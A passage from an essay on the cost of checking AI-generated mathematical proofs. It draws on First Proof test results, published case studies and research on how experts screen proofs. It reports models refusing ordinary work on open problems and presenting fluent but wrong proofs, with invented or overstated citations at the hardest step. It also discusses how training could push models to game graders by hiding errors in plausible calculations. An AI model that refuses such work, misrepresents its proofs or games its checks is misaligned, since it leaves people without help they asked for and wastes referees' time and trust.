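| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Not given | $8–$516 | 3 of 4 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Two to three weeks for a strong graduate student (estimate) | $8–$673 | 0 of 4 |

The gap between proving time and checking time is widest for Problem 6. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy both worked seriously for four to five months. If they worked full-time, they spent at least 170 working days in total. The three referees had two days for three solutions, or two referee-days for each. Greene and McCoy were trying to prove a larger conjecture, so their time covers more than the statement they gave to First Proof. But even if only a tenth of it went into that statement, finding the proof took about eight times as many person-days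 as checking a solution.

The gap for problem 5 is also wide. Its three authors needed four to five weeks in total, while checking a solution took about 1.5 referee-days. They had to combine their expertise, because some had the idea for the main argument and others knew how to prove the estimates it depended on.

It is much less clear that checking was quicker on problem 7, which asks whether a certain geometric object can always be shrunk to a point. After about an hour, Sucharit Sarkar and his two co-authors had proved that the object has a weaker version of this property. They spent another two or three hours trying to extend the proof, then looked for a counterexample and found one immediately. Based on the schedule, the referees spent an estimated 12 hours on each solution, or four to six hours on each report. Each report therefore took at least as long as the three to four hours the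 team worked, but less than the nine to twelve hours its three members spent in total.

The schedule doesn't show that the referees needed that long. All four systems found counterexamples, which are often easy to check, and the referees may have had time to spare. But checking might take as long as proving here. Sarkar wrote that the challenge lay in understanding a new definition, and that its properties were fairly easy to deduce after that. The authors had invented the definition, so they already understood it when their three or four hours began. A referee has to understand it first, and having an answer to check saves little of that work.

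The human times also depend heavily on what the prover already knows. Problem 1 took its authors several days, but one referee thought an expert who knew two recent lines of work well could have solved it in a few hours. Schwartz thought a good graduate student who knew his earlier theorem could solve problem 2 fairly quickly, while someone who didn't might work on it for years. All three passing solutions to problem 2 closely followed his published proof. The shorter estimates are more relevant for a system that has absorbed the literature.

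For the harder problems, the old assumption that checking a proof takes much less time than finding one still holds when people do both, but not when an AI system finds the proof. ChatGPT's logged running time was about 39 minutes per problem, while a single referee's report took several hours. This comparison slightly favors ChatGPT because half of its solutions didn't pass, though the referees had to read those too.

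### The third batch

The second batch tested models that were available in May 2026, and newer ones have since overtaken them. First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists five systems. Two came from AI companies. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra again received only a prompt, and Anthropic's Siege uses Claude Opus 5.5. ProofCouncil returned with Astra and several other new models. MerLean also used Astra. The fifth system, Humanize, was the first in these tests to use an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The organisers ran all five between October 2 and 5 on ten new problems whose human proofs were up to 12 pages long.

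They also changed the grading so that referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), which describes another system's attempt at the same problems, reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or better. A missing answer scored zero, so a wrong proof could score lower than no proof at all.

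ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three and Humanize none. At least one system solved each problem. In its press release of October 14, First Proof (2026) puts ProofCouncil's bill at $1,888 and Astra's at $36, or $3.60 a problem. OpenAI's system solved two more problems than in June for less than a third of the money, and ProofCouncil's bill fell by about 40%. The press release also credits ProofCouncil with two more correct answers than in June, which implies seven then, but the June report gives it six. First Proof may be counting problem 6, which Abouzaid and colleagues thought ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved if the technical errors hadn't stopped it. The two sets of results aren't strictly comparable because the problems and the scoring were new.

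The time for checking hardly changed. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University on October 8 and 9, which again makes 60 referee-days. Siege gave no answer to five problems, so there were at most 45 solutions, and each had at least 1.3 referee-days on average. The organisers brought the same number of people together for two days again, so these figures don't show that checking got faster. The estimate excludes any work done between the meeting and October 14, when grading officially ended.

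At $45 an hour, 1.3 referee-days cost about $480, roughly 130 times the price of one Astra answer. The ratio for ChatGPT's answers in June was a little over 40, and nearly all of the change comes from cheaper generation. ProofCouncil's answers cost $189 each on average, which makes the ratio about 2.5, and a single referee's report would cost about as much as the answer.

The new scoring rule may save some of the referees' time. Siege submitted five answers, three of them correct, and withheld five others that the referees didn't have to read. Humanize cost about $2,000 to run, and every solution it submitted contained major errors. If it answered all ten problems and the referees divided their time evenly, they spent about 13 working days on its solutions.

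Even the better systems leave readers extra work. First Proof reports that only four of Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received negative scores for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct.

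## What mathematicians report about time spent on AI proofs

The First Proof referees had two days to review a fixed set of solutions, so their schedule can't show how long mathematicians spend on an AI proof without a deadline. Some people who use AI in their own research have published such times, but they tend to be precise about how long the AI system worked and vague about how long people spent checking.

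### Checks that took longer than the search

The fullest account concerns AdaBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many weak rules into one good predictor. In each round, it picks the rule that does best on the training examples, then gives more weight to the examples that rule got wrong. In 2012, Rudin, Schapire and Daubechies asked whether the weights always settle into a repeating cycle. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (Wang, 2026) gives a counterexample.

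It runs two small learning problems side by side. AdaBoost works on them in bursts of five rounds, and each burst goes to the problem whose weights are further from a cycle that both are approaching. A burst cuts that distance to about 31% for the first problem and about 45% for the second. The two therefore take turns, and in the long run the first problem gets about 40% of the bursts. The exact share is irrational, while a repeating pattern would give a ratio of two whole numbers, so neither the turns nor the weights ever settle into a repeating pattern.

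The work took roughly two weeks. GPT-5.4 Pro attempted the proofs, and Claude Opus 4.6 read the attempts in fresh conversations and suggested next steps. Wang chose among the suggestions, copied summaries between the models, and got around their refusals to work on a problem they recognised as open. The breakthrough came after about ten failed attempts, when Claude proposed building a counterexample from two competing systems.

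Wang also logged how long GPT-5.4 Pro took to respond:

| Activity | Prompts | Model time |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration and failed attempts | 45 | 18.9 hours |
| Construction and refinement | 67 | 32.7 hours |
| Verification | 21 | 12.5 hours |
| Total | 133 | 64.1 hours |

Verification was the longest part of the project for people, though it took only a fifth of the model time. They needed over a month to check the solution after the models first produced it, mainly because the write-up had gaps and ambiguities. Asking the models to criticise the proof reduced the number of false claims but didn't catch every error.

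Some of the work went into a program that checks sixteen finite statements in exact arithmetic. A second version uses different algebra software, but both follow the same specification, so a mistake in it would affect both. Readers have to compare each statement with the lemma that relies on it and follow the rest of the argument themselves.

Wang concludes that working with AI "mostly shifts the human effort from generating arguments to verifying them". Wang adds that this was still far less work than producing the proof from scratch, since the problem had been open for nearly 15 years. First Proof's harder problems show the same pattern.

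Wang also spent part of the month rewriting much of the solution for clarity. The first version was harder to check than necessary. After submission, newer models helped shrink the counterexample from 10³⁰ training examples to 2,500 and halved the number of regions the program has to examine. Checking would probably have taken less time if these changes had come first.

With a longer proof, the author may publish before the check is finished. Kac's walk produces a random rotation in *n* dimensions. Each step picks two of the *n* coordinate axes at random and rotates the plane they span by a random angle. Earlier in 2026, Pillai and Smith had proved that after a number of steps proportional to *n*² log *n*, the result is practically indistinguishable from a uniformly random rotation. Liu (2026), in *Kac's Walk on Rotation Matrices Mixes in Θ(n²) Steps*, claims to remove the log *n* factor.

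Half of the theorem is easy to check. Describing a rotation in *n* dimensions takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 numbers, and each step contributes only one random angle, so a walk with fewer steps can reach only a negligible share of all rotations. The proof of the other half, that a constant multiple of this many steps is enough, takes up nearly all of a paper of more than 85 pages.

Liu spent about three days finding and organising the proof with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which ran GPT-5.6 Sol, and another day on repairs and consistency checks. Some agents looked for counterexamples to proposed lemmas, and Liu dropped several claims because of the ones they found. A collaborator later ran two more audits with Claude Opus 5. By the August 29 version, Liu had reviewed the theorem, the cited sources, the overall structure and the main reductions, but hadn't finished a line-by-line check of several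 technical derivations. Liu therefore calls the paper a preliminary report and asks readers to report errors.

One reader would need about 30 to 40 hours to check all 85 pages at the First Proof referees' pace of roughly four to six hours for up to 12 pages. That is comparable to three days of intensive searching. The check would probably take longer, since Liu's readers have no human proof to compare it with.

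Liu's review resembles the outline-first reading that Rowland recommends to referees. A journal referee who stops at the outline can hope that the author has worked through the rest, but in this case the author hadn't yet done so.

Even a short proof can be too hard for a willing specialist to check. *Even more on AI and math*, a blog post by a theoretical computer scientist, discusses a problem the author first posed publicly in 2015. A colleague, Ryan O'Donnell, asked ChatGPT 5.5 Pro to prove that a certain problem is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP). The model ran for nearly an hour and returned more than seven pages. O'Donnell and the author both had the AI look for errors and test many examples, and it found nothing wrong.

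The author then tried to read the proof. It looked well written, but it gave little intuition and introduced more notation than the author could keep in mind. The author decided it would be easier to prove the theorem again. The new proof fills two pages and proves slightly more. Writing it took "quite a while" and put the author behind on other work.

The specialist had once failed to solve the problem, yet expected that proving the result would take less work than reading an AI proof that was probably correct. The specialist did get a hint from the AI proof about which way the answer would go. The specialist also cared about the problem and wanted a more satisfying proof, so part of the effort went into understanding the result rather than checking the AI proof. Nobody reports having checked the seven-page AI proof line by line.

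### Checks that went quickly

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows only slightly faster than *n*, and more slowly than *n*^(1+ε) for every fixed ε above zero. An internal OpenAI model disproved this in May 2026. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) gives a shorter version of the proof that people had checked. Its explicit value of ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value is enough to disprove the conjecture.

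Erdős's best example was a square grid. Some distances occur very often in a grid because some whole numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. For instance, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Rescaling the grid turns one of these common distances into 1. The AI proof replaces the whole numbers behind the grid with richer number systems, using larger and larger systems as the number of points grows. Known theorems guarantee that suitable systems exist. A reader who knows these theorems has two short lemmas left to check. The first shows that the systems contain enough numbers of absolute value 1, and the second turns those numbers into points with many unit distances.

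Two mathematicians at OpenAI asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew this part of number theory. He writes that it didn't take him long to convince himself that it was correct, but he doesn't say how many hours he spent.

The group started work before OpenAI's announcement, which *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) dates to Wednesday, May 20. Litt recalls thinking about variants of the proof over the weekend after he was asked to check it, so he must have had it for several days. Thomas Bloom, a coauthor, had put the problem on a list of top ten Erdős problems on April 16 and was surprised to see it solved a month later, which suggests that the group had days rather than weeks to work before the announcement.

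Nine mathematicians signed the paper, although El Louadi's account mentions five. They may not all have checked the proof independently, since W. T. Gowers writes that he lacks the background in algebraic number theory to assess it in detail. People had used Codex to refine the AI's exposition, and Alon and colleagues don't say how long that took.

Another of the nine, Victor Wang, thinks the checking went smoothly because the complete argument fits into a few pages for readers with a semester or two of graduate algebraic number theory. He suspects that people might have been less willing to spend time on the details if the digested proof had been a bit longer. If he is right, people may be even less willing to check an 85-page proof in detail.

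Melanie Matchett Wood believes that if someone had gathered the same experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent reading and thinking about the AI's solution. If she is right, the AI saved these experts little time once they were working on the problem. But it gave them a reason to work on it, since nobody would otherwise have assembled them to disprove a conjecture that most people believed.

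Her estimate is hard to test. Jacob Tsimerman, also among the nine, had briefly tried and failed to build a counterexample from related number systems. He warns that it's tempting to call a finished proof obvious. The group also simplified and generalised the argument, so the time Wood has in mind includes digesting the proof as well as checking it.

A check can also go quickly because software has already removed most of the wrong proofs. *Lower Bounds for Advection-Diffusion Equations* (An and Xu, 2026) presents three theorems that limit how quickly flow and diffusion can even out a substance, such as dye, in a fluid. An AI system called QED wrote the proofs in under 36 hours for about $600. A human expert supplied the questions but gave no hints.

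QED surveys the literature, plans a proof, writes it and has another agent check it. If the check fails, QED revises the plan or tries again with the same one. It produced 66 candidate proofs and accepted 14, and the expert confirmed that all 14 were correct. In this case, the check let the expert concentrate on 14 proofs instead of 66, but how far people can trust such a verifier in general remains to be discussed.

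The layout of the proofs also helps a reader. The first theorem is that, without diffusion, a standard measure of how unmixed the dye is can't fall faster than a constant divided by 1 + *t*², where *t* is time. QED breaks the dye pattern into waves and follows one in six labelled steps. The flow preserves the wave's total energy and can only move it to finer scales at a limited rate, so at any time at least half the energy remains at scales coarse enough to keep the measure above the bound. Each step is a standard estimate that a specialist can check separately.

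Someone still had to compare the output with the request. For another theorem, An and Xu asked the system to show that the theorem's bound was the best possible. They note that the system didn't fully understand the request, but they left its argument in the paper for completeness.

*How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research* describes how a group of machine-learning theorists used AI to write a 50-page paper in three weeks, when it would normally have taken months. The AI's proofs were right perhaps three-quarters of the time, and the theorists corrected the rest as they went, so the three weeks include at least the checking needed to find those errors.

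They already knew the outlines of the proofs and mainly used AI to fill in the details. A reader who starts with a plan can notice where a proof departs from it. Reviewers at machine-learning conferences don't have this advantage. According to the same article, a significant number of low-quality papers polished with AI have got surprisingly far through review before anyone noticed.

### The times side by side

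| Result | Time or money to produce | Time to check | Who checked | Left unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost counterexample (Wang) | About two weeks, including 64 hours of model time; roughly $1,250 at list prices | Over a month | Wang, with computer algebra and feedback from three colleagues | Nothing reported |
| Kac's walk (Liu) | About three days, plus one day of repairs and audits | Unfinished on August 29 | Liu, plus AI audits | Several technical derivations, line by line |
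| NP-hardness proof (*Even more on AI and math*) | Nearly an hour | Given up; a new proof took "quite a while" | The person who posed the problem, with AI | Much of the AI's proof |
| Unit distance counterexample (Alon and colleagues) | Not given | "Not long" for Litt; probably days for the group | Litt and other specialists | Nothing reported |
| Advection-diffusion bounds (An and Xu) | About $600 and under 36 hours | Not given | One expert, after an AI verifier | Apparently the 52 rejected candidates |
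| 50-page paper (*How AI is changing the nature of mathematical research*) | Three weeks, including corrections | Not separated | The authors | Nothing reported |

None of these accounts gives the number of expert hours spent on checking. Only Wang gives durations for both producing and checking a proof, and both are in calendar time, which doesn't show how much work was done. For example, checking a proof for an hour a day over a month is less work than searching for one full-time for two weeks.

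At the $45 an hour that *Scientific sinkhole* gives for referees, the $1,250 for GPT-5.4 Pro would buy roughly 28 hours, or a little over an hour per working day for a month. If people spent more time than that checking the AdaBoost proof, the checking cost more than the computing. This comparison makes checking look less expensive relative to computing than it was, because the $1,250 is an estimate of what the output would have cost at the prices OpenAI charges software developers, and Wang used ordinary monthly subscriptions. In the other direction, the $1,250 leaves out all use of Claude and the human effort that went into the search.

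An and Xu spent $600, which would pay for about 13 hours of a referee's time, or less than an hour for each of the 14 accepted proofs. If the expert took longer than that, checking cost more than generating here too, even though every proof was correct.

Proof length explains only some of the difference between the quick and slow cases. Seven pages were too much for a specialist who had thought about the problem for years, whereas a group that knew the proof's outline in advance produced and corrected 50 pages in three weeks. Readers of the unit distance proof had to learn one new idea and could rely on theory they already knew, while the NP-hardness proof had a lot of new notation and hardly any explanation of why it worked.

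### Why these times may mislead

People mostly write papers about proofs that turned out well. Wood points out that the unit distance result doesn't show the times AI has wrongly claimed to have a proof. She expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people it has a proof than to produce a correct one. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* reports that during First Proof's February round, the organiser Lauren Williams complained that a model will produce a solution 90% of the time and sound confident about it. Litt looked over many of the attempts in circulation and found them largely bogus.

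The table leaves out nearly all the time that people spend on such failures. Even Wang, who logged the model's failed attempts, didn't log how long people took to reject them. Wrong proofs are often quicker to deal with, so the average AI proof may need less checking than those in the table. But someone who wants one correct theorem also has to spend time rejecting all the wrong proofs.

Most of the checkers also knew the problem before they saw the proof. Wang and Liu directed the searches themselves. Xu had already proved a less explicit version of one of the advection-diffusion bounds with another mathematician. A journal referee without this background would probably need longer to check the same proof. But authors have to repair gaps and rewrite unclear passages, while a referee can send the paper back. The checkers include this extra work in "checking" and don't report it separately.

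Some of the people reporting have an interest in the result. An is one of the developers of QED, and the paper presents the verifier's perfect record as a reason to trust it. OpenAI chose whom to ask about the unit distance proof and when to announce it. These interests don't make the proofs less correct, and other mathematicians can read them, but people are more likely to publicise a check that went well. Liu's report is more convincing because it reports an unfinished check, although the three-day figure is Liu's own reconstruction.

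The unit distance proof is probably the least typical case. Noga Alon believes every mathematician working in combinatorial geometry has thought about the problem. Erdős offered $500 for a solution, and a proof of such a famous result was bound to attract expert readers. The nine authors thank research councils and foundations for supporting them, so these funders and the authors' universities probably paid for much of their time.

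Few proofs get this treatment. *Even more on AI and math* mentions another researcher who already has a batch of AI-generated proofs and hasn't found time to write them up. The person who had posed the problem was the obvious reader for the NP-hardness proof, but gave up on it. Liu, whose proof is many times longer, has to hope that readers will volunteer.

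## Whether quick screening still works on AI proofs

Long before AI, mathematicians received wrong proofs of famous conjectures. They rarely read them to the end, because warning signs often let them stop within minutes. Experts can handle many bad AI proofs if the same signs work on them, but otherwise they may have to spend hours on a proof before rejecting it.

### Ten warning signs

In January 2008, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Ten Signs a Claimed Mathematical Breakthrough is Wrong*, asked how a reader can decide within ten minutes whether a complicated solution to a decades-old problem is worth reading. He listed ten reasons for suspicion:

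1. The authors don't use TeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics.
2. They misunderstand the question.
3. Their method would also prove something much stronger, which may be false.
4. Their approach conflicts with a known impossibility theorem.
5. By the end, firm claims have turned into phrases like "seems to work".
6. The paper plunges into technicalities without a new idea.
7. It ignores earlier work.
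8. It spends pages on standard material.
9. It dwells on the practical or philosophical importance of the result.
10. The techniques seem too weak for the problem.

Aaronson grants that the author's identity also matters, but he left it out of his tests because he saw a danger of elitism. He warns that a paper can pass all ten tests and still be wrong, or fail some and be right. *Quick tests for checking whether a new math result is plausible* (2011) recommends such tests as an initial screen, after claimed proofs of P ≠ NP and the Collatz conjecture had run into problems.

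Some of these signs test the mathematics. Suppose a paper claims that no fast method can solve 3SAT. In a 3SAT puzzle, each unknown is either true or false, and each condition offers three ways to satisfy it. A typical bad proof relies on the number of possible solutions doubling with every unknown, and on each one taking some time to rule out. The same reasoning applies to 2SAT, where each condition offers two ways, but computer scientists have a fast method for 2SAT. The reader therefore knows the proof is wrong without having to find the faulty line. A commenter on Aaronson's post recalls pointing this out to an author, who replied that his lemma was false for 2SAT because a fast method exists.

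Such a test can catch experts' errors too. Aaronson wrote his list after a serious mathematician claimed a fast method for deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. The mathematician retracted the claim, and someone else argued that his approach, if sound, would have implied P = NP. A quick test may also rest on a lot of earlier work. Aaronson once spent four months proving an impossibility theorem, which later let him reject one or two papers without reading them.

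Other signs are evidence about the author. Aaronson reckons that rejecting proofs not written in TeX catches at least 60% of wrong breakthroughs, even though TeX doesn't make a proof correct. This works because people learn TeX, notation, the literature and which steps need explaining in the same years as they learn to prove theorems. In Live Science's *Proof by intimidation*, Terence Tao explains that terrible mathematicians used to be terrible writers too, who would "emphasize the wrong things". Readers could therefore use the writing, which takes minutes to judge, as a stand-in for the proof.

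The signs about new ideas and weak techniques are more reliable the harder people have already tried to prove the result. If routine calculations could solve a famous problem, someone would probably have solved it. That inference is much weaker for a lemma that few people have looked at.

### What experts do when they read a proof

For *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, Weber (2008) asked eight active mathematicians to think aloud while judging arguments in number theory, which none of them specialised in. He presented the first four arguments as students' attempts to prove that if 3 divides *n*², then 3 divides *n*. Six of the eight judged all four in less than ten minutes.

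Weber then showed them arguments that a mathematician might submit to an expository journal. Two came from published papers, a colleague had written another, and Weber had made up an invalid one himself. After 45 minutes, five of the eight mathematicians had looked at only two arguments. They had spent less than three minutes on the average student argument and more than 20 on each of these, although the mathematics was still at the level of an advanced undergraduate course. Weber also found that mathematicians check a proof differently when they believe a colleague wrote it rather than a student.

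The clearest evidence that experts can spot errors quickly comes from Inglis and Alcock's *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, which tracked the eyes of 12 mathematicians and 18 first-year undergraduates as they read six short proofs. The mathematicians reliably rejected the three proofs that contained clear mistakes, but the students didn't. The mathematicians took roughly two minutes per proof, judging from the time they spent looking at formulae. The students took about as long, but spent 55% of their time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, presumably to work out why one followed from the other.

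The same mathematicians split six to six on a proof that used properties of the number *e* without stating which definition it used. One thought it was probably valid but complained of assumptions "hidden under the hood". Experts may therefore disagree about a step that the author has left out, even though they quickly agree that a false step is false. They agree more when the form of argument is familiar. In an online study described by Davies, Alcock and Jones (2021), nearly 100 mathematicians judged five proofs. More than 98% agreed on two textbook proofs and on an argument that only listed examples, but only 62% accepted a computer-assisted proof and 39% a purely visual one.

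Experts may not read the way they say they do. Many referees report skimming a paper for its outline first, but the mathematicians in the eye-tracking study spent, on average, half of their reading time on a proof before first looking at its last line. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching mathematicians read mathematics*, repeated the exercise with research papers and again found no sign of skimming. These readers knew that researchers were watching them, and nobody had asked them whether the paper was worth their time, so they may skim more when sorting unsolicited proofs. If they don't, quick rejections probably come from careful reading that stops early.

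Mathematicians also rely on a proof's earlier readers. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine successful researchers and combined their answers with Weber's earlier results. They found that mathematicians may trust the people who have already read a proof, go through it line by line, or break it into blocks and ask whether the blocks fit together. Two of the nine said they generally assume that published proofs are correct. A new AI proof has no earlier readers to trust. Someone who reads it in blocks may accept a block because it cites a theorem, without looking the theorem up.

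### Signs that AI has broken

First Proof required all solutions in its June test to be submitted in LaTeX, a version of TeX, so Aaronson's first sign of a wrong proof, that it isn't written in TeX, would have caught none of them. Language models learn notation and style from a vast number of papers and can use both in an argument that fails. Tao says that "AI has broken that signal".

The referees' comments on ChatGPT 5.5 Pro support his point. They found its solution to problem 8 generally lucid and readable but rejected it because the crucial step was missing. One referee described its solution to problem 6 as "not well written", but it passed as essentially flawless. Princeton's Momus produced an even clumsier solution to problem 7, writing that something "structurally mandates" an inequality. A referee found this wording egregious, but the mathematics was correct.

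In First Proof's February trial, mathematicians had already noticed that AI proofs can be less reliable than their fluency suggests. Daniel Litt told Scientific American that models will cite a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or bury a mistake deep in a tedious calculation. Students make errors too, he said, but they aren't trying to, whereas "the models are not very honest". Mohammed Abouzaid said his reaction to some errors was "No human who would know what all these words mean would make this mistake!" A human author who uses a technical term correctly for ten pages probably knows what it means, so a referee can check basic points less closely. The same fluency in an AI proof is much less reassuring.

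A misleading outline can also accompany a correct proof. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 1 included a summary of its strategy that one referee called "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description", though the technical details were all correct. Someone who read only the outline might have rejected the proof.

Failing to cite earlier work has also become a poor sign of error. Abouzaid and colleagues list missing citations in ten of the 17 solutions that passed, and at least three of GPT-6 Astra's seven correct solutions in October had inadequate citations. A human author who doesn't cite the relevant papers often hasn't read them, but an AI system may reproduce methods from papers in its training data without citing them.

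A proof without a new idea may now deserve a more patient reading, too. AI systems did best on problems, such as problem 2, that resembled earlier results, and a reader who required a new idea would have rejected some of their most reliable work. On harder problems, the lack of an idea still matters. Johannes Schmitt, a member of the ProofCouncil team, told Castelvecchi that some failed attempts were missing "one more critical and unexpected idea".

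Readers may eventually be able to screen AI proofs by the system's record, as they screen human proofs by the author's. In June, ChatGPT passed half of the problems, which is almost no help in judging its next proof. ProofCouncil passed nine out of ten in October. That rate would be more useful if it held up on problems outside the test, but readers still couldn't tell from it which proofs were wrong.

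### How referees caught the bad proofs

The referees rejected 19 solutions in June. Abouzaid and colleagues don't report how long the rejections took, but their summaries of the reasons for each give some idea of how much a reader had to know. They label each solution with its problem number and a letter for the system: A for ProofCouncil, B for UCLA's Moonshot, C for ChatGPT and D for Momus. The following grouping by main fault is rough because several solutions had more than one.

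| Main fault | Rejected solutions | What a reader needs to notice it |
|---|---|---|
| Openly incomplete | 2D, 4A, 5B, 5D, 9D | The solution's own caveats |
| Wrong answer, or an answer to another question | 1D, 3D, 4B, 8D, 10B | The question and, in three cases, the right answer |
| False formula or definition | 4D, 10D | A simple test or the correct definition |
| Hard step rests on a wrong citation or an unsupported claim | 3B, 3C, 4C, 5C, 6D, 8A, 8C | Knowledge of which step is hard, and often the cited paper |

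Twelve of the 19 fall into the first three groups, where a specialist could probably find the fault early. So screening still works on many AI proofs, as it did for Litt when he looked over the February attempts. But the referees in June had an advantage with 1D, 3D and 8D. People had already solved the problems, so the referees could reject a proof for reaching the wrong answer, which nobody can do on an open problem.

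Solution 4D shows that a test of the mathematics can be quick. Problem 4 is about maps between four-dimensional boxes. The first page of Momus's solution stated two inequalities, and a referee asked what would happen to them if both boxes grew by the same factor *c*. The left sides grow by *c*⁴ and the right sides by *c*⁵. Enlarging both boxes doesn't affect the conditions of the problem, so a correct inequality would have to hold at every size. These two can't hold at every size because their sides grow at different rates, just as no inequality between a cube's surface area and its volume holds for all cubes. The referee didn't need the rest of the solution or the correct proof to see this.

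ChatGPT's attempt at the same problem, 4C, looks much more respectable. It quotes a theorem from an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who set the problem, and easily deduces the required result. But the theorem is essentially the result ChatGPT was supposed to prove, and it doesn't appear in the proposition ChatGPT cites from Guth's paper. All three referees noticed this. Anyone can check the citation by opening the paper, but a reader has to become suspicious first, and a short proof that relies on a powerful published theorem isn't necessarily wrong.

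In 3C, a specialist could have become suspicious because the result was so strong. Problem 3 asks for which probabilities *p* a certain inequality about weighted random sums always holds. The people who set it had proved the inequality for all *p* up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and suspected that extending this to 1/3 might be about as hard as settling a conjecture open for almost 40 years. ChatGPT claimed to prove it for all *p* up to 1/3, using two lemmas that its sources didn't contain. The referees noted that a slightly weaker version of one lemma would imply a form of another open conjecture. This is Aaronson's third sign, and a reader can spot it only by knowing which related problems are hard.

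Solution 5C needed an even closer look. Problem 5 is to determine whether a quantity that changes randomly over time can have more than one invariant distribution, meaning a pattern of probabilities that stays the same as time passes. ChatGPT claimed a complete proof that there is only one. It correctly showed that such a distribution exists, but its argument for uniqueness relied on a published result that holds "almost everywhere", meaning that exceptions are allowed if their total probability is zero. ChatGPT cited the result as if it held everywhere.

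The difference between "almost every" and "every" starting point matters when, for example, a ball bounces around forever in one of two rooms with no door between them. The distribution of the ball's long-run position in the left room gives the right room a probability of zero, so a statement that holds for almost every starting point under that distribution can fail throughout the right room. Such a theorem therefore can't rule out the right room's separate invariant distribution, whereas a theorem about every starting point could.

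The solution called the stronger property its "key point", which is where an expert would have put the emphasis. Abouzaid and colleagues think a non-expert would have had trouble isolating the error. To find it, a reader has to look up the cited result, notice that the solution dropped the word "almost", and understand that the uniqueness proof fails without the stronger version.

### Meticulous until the hard step

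The referees did notice a new warning sign. Nikhil Srivastava, one of First Proof's organisers, told Moskowitz that some answers had an unusual "texture", with many citations for routine steps and less detail at the difficult ones. Abouzaid and colleagues also describe solutions that are meticulous in the easy parts but justify the hardest claim by citing "standard arguments" or a paper that doesn't contain it.

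ChatGPT's failures fit this description especially well. Five of its ten solutions didn't pass, and all five relied on a citation or a vague appeal to known methods for the hardest part. In 8C, for example, it covered easy material at length, then dealt with the crucial claim in one vague paragraph that cited several important but irrelevant works. In 10C, it cited a paper for the main technical result without explaining how to apply it. By contrast, eight of Momus's nine rejected solutions had one of the more visible faults.

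ChatGPT's instructions may have contributed. In its prompt, OpenAI asked for "complete proofs or careful citations" for every intermediate statement and told the model not to return until it had a complete proof. A model that can't prove a step violates these instructions if it admits this, but could appear to follow them by inventing a citation. ProofCouncil and the UCLA harness, which relied mainly on the same underlying model, returned openly incomplete solutions to problems 4 and 5 respectively. The scoring in First Proof's October round, which could penalize a wrong proof more than a missing one, gives developers a reason to let their systems admit failure.

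Excessive detail about routine steps, which is half of the new sign, is of little use by itself. It is on Aaronson's list, but in June it was also common in correct proofs. All four solutions to problem 7 passed, although they explained standard facts at greater length than necessary and skipped some of the less standard arguments. UCLA's correct solution to problem 9 justified a step with the identity (*d* − 1) − *b* = *d* − *b* − 1. Calling a result "standard" doesn't show that a proof is wrong either. ProofCouncil's solution to problem 9 used the word for results from recent papers, and those results existed and supported the steps that relied on them.

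Wrong citations are more informative. The referees mention them in at least ten of the 22 solutions that failed and in only three of the 17 that passed. Some of the citation errors in passing solutions were harmless. In problem 2, ChatGPT credited a result to the wrong mathematician, and in problem 9 it cited the right paper for a theorem but gave the wrong location within it. A reader who checked only that the required theorem exists would have accepted both.

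Quick screening would work much better on these solutions than claims that the signals no longer work might suggest. Rejecting every solution with a wrong citation or one of the faults in the first three rows of the table would catch 20 of the 22 failures and throw out three correct solutions. It would miss only 6D, which referees found free of errors until an unjustified claim at the end, and 8B, which had major gaps in two lemmas.

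It is also too optimistic, because it applies the rule to faults that specialists had already found, sometimes with the human solution beside them. Finding the wrong citation in 5C required someone who understood the theory. Looking up every reference can take hours, so a reader who wants to save time has to know which one supports the hard step. The rule also fails to separate ProofCouncil's solution to problem 10 from nonsense, although the referees considered its approach correct. Screening AI proofs therefore takes longer than Aaronson's ten minutes and depends more on expertise, but it still takes less work than checking every line.

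### Training models against the signs

The new sign may not last. First Proof published the AI solutions and the referee reports in June, so developers can study what the referees disliked and train their models to avoid it. Tao warned in Live Science that AI systems given a goal will "cheat like crazy" to reach it. If graders penalise the phrase "standard arguments", a model can improve its score either by proving the missing step or by writing two pages of plausible calculation that end in the right formula.

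The model is more likely to take the second option when it can't prove the step and the grader is unlikely to read the calculation closely. That would replace a visible gap with the kind of buried mistake Litt described. A referee can object to a vague paragraph immediately, but has to find the faulty line to reject two pages of calculation. Training could therefore make AI proofs better on average while making the remaining bad ones slower to reject. The June results can't show which effect would dominate, since they cover each system at a single point in time.

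Tests of the mathematics should hold up better. An inequality passes a scaling check only if its two sides grow at the same rate, so a model can't pass the check without avoiding that error. A reader who opens the cited paper will find that an invented theorem isn't there. But these tests catch only the errors they were made for. ChatGPT's source for 5C was real and close to what the proof needed, so a program that only confirmed the reference would have accepted it.

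## When checking a gap becomes proving a lemma

A reader who finds a false step in a proof can stop there. A step that might be true but that the author hasn't justified takes more work to check, because someone has to do the author's job and try to prove it as a lemma.

### Why length is a poor guide

Suppose an informal proof uses one of these claims about every positive whole number *n*, and introduces it with "it is easy to see that":

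1. *n*² + *n* is even.
2. *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime.
3. 2*n* + 2 is the sum of two primes.

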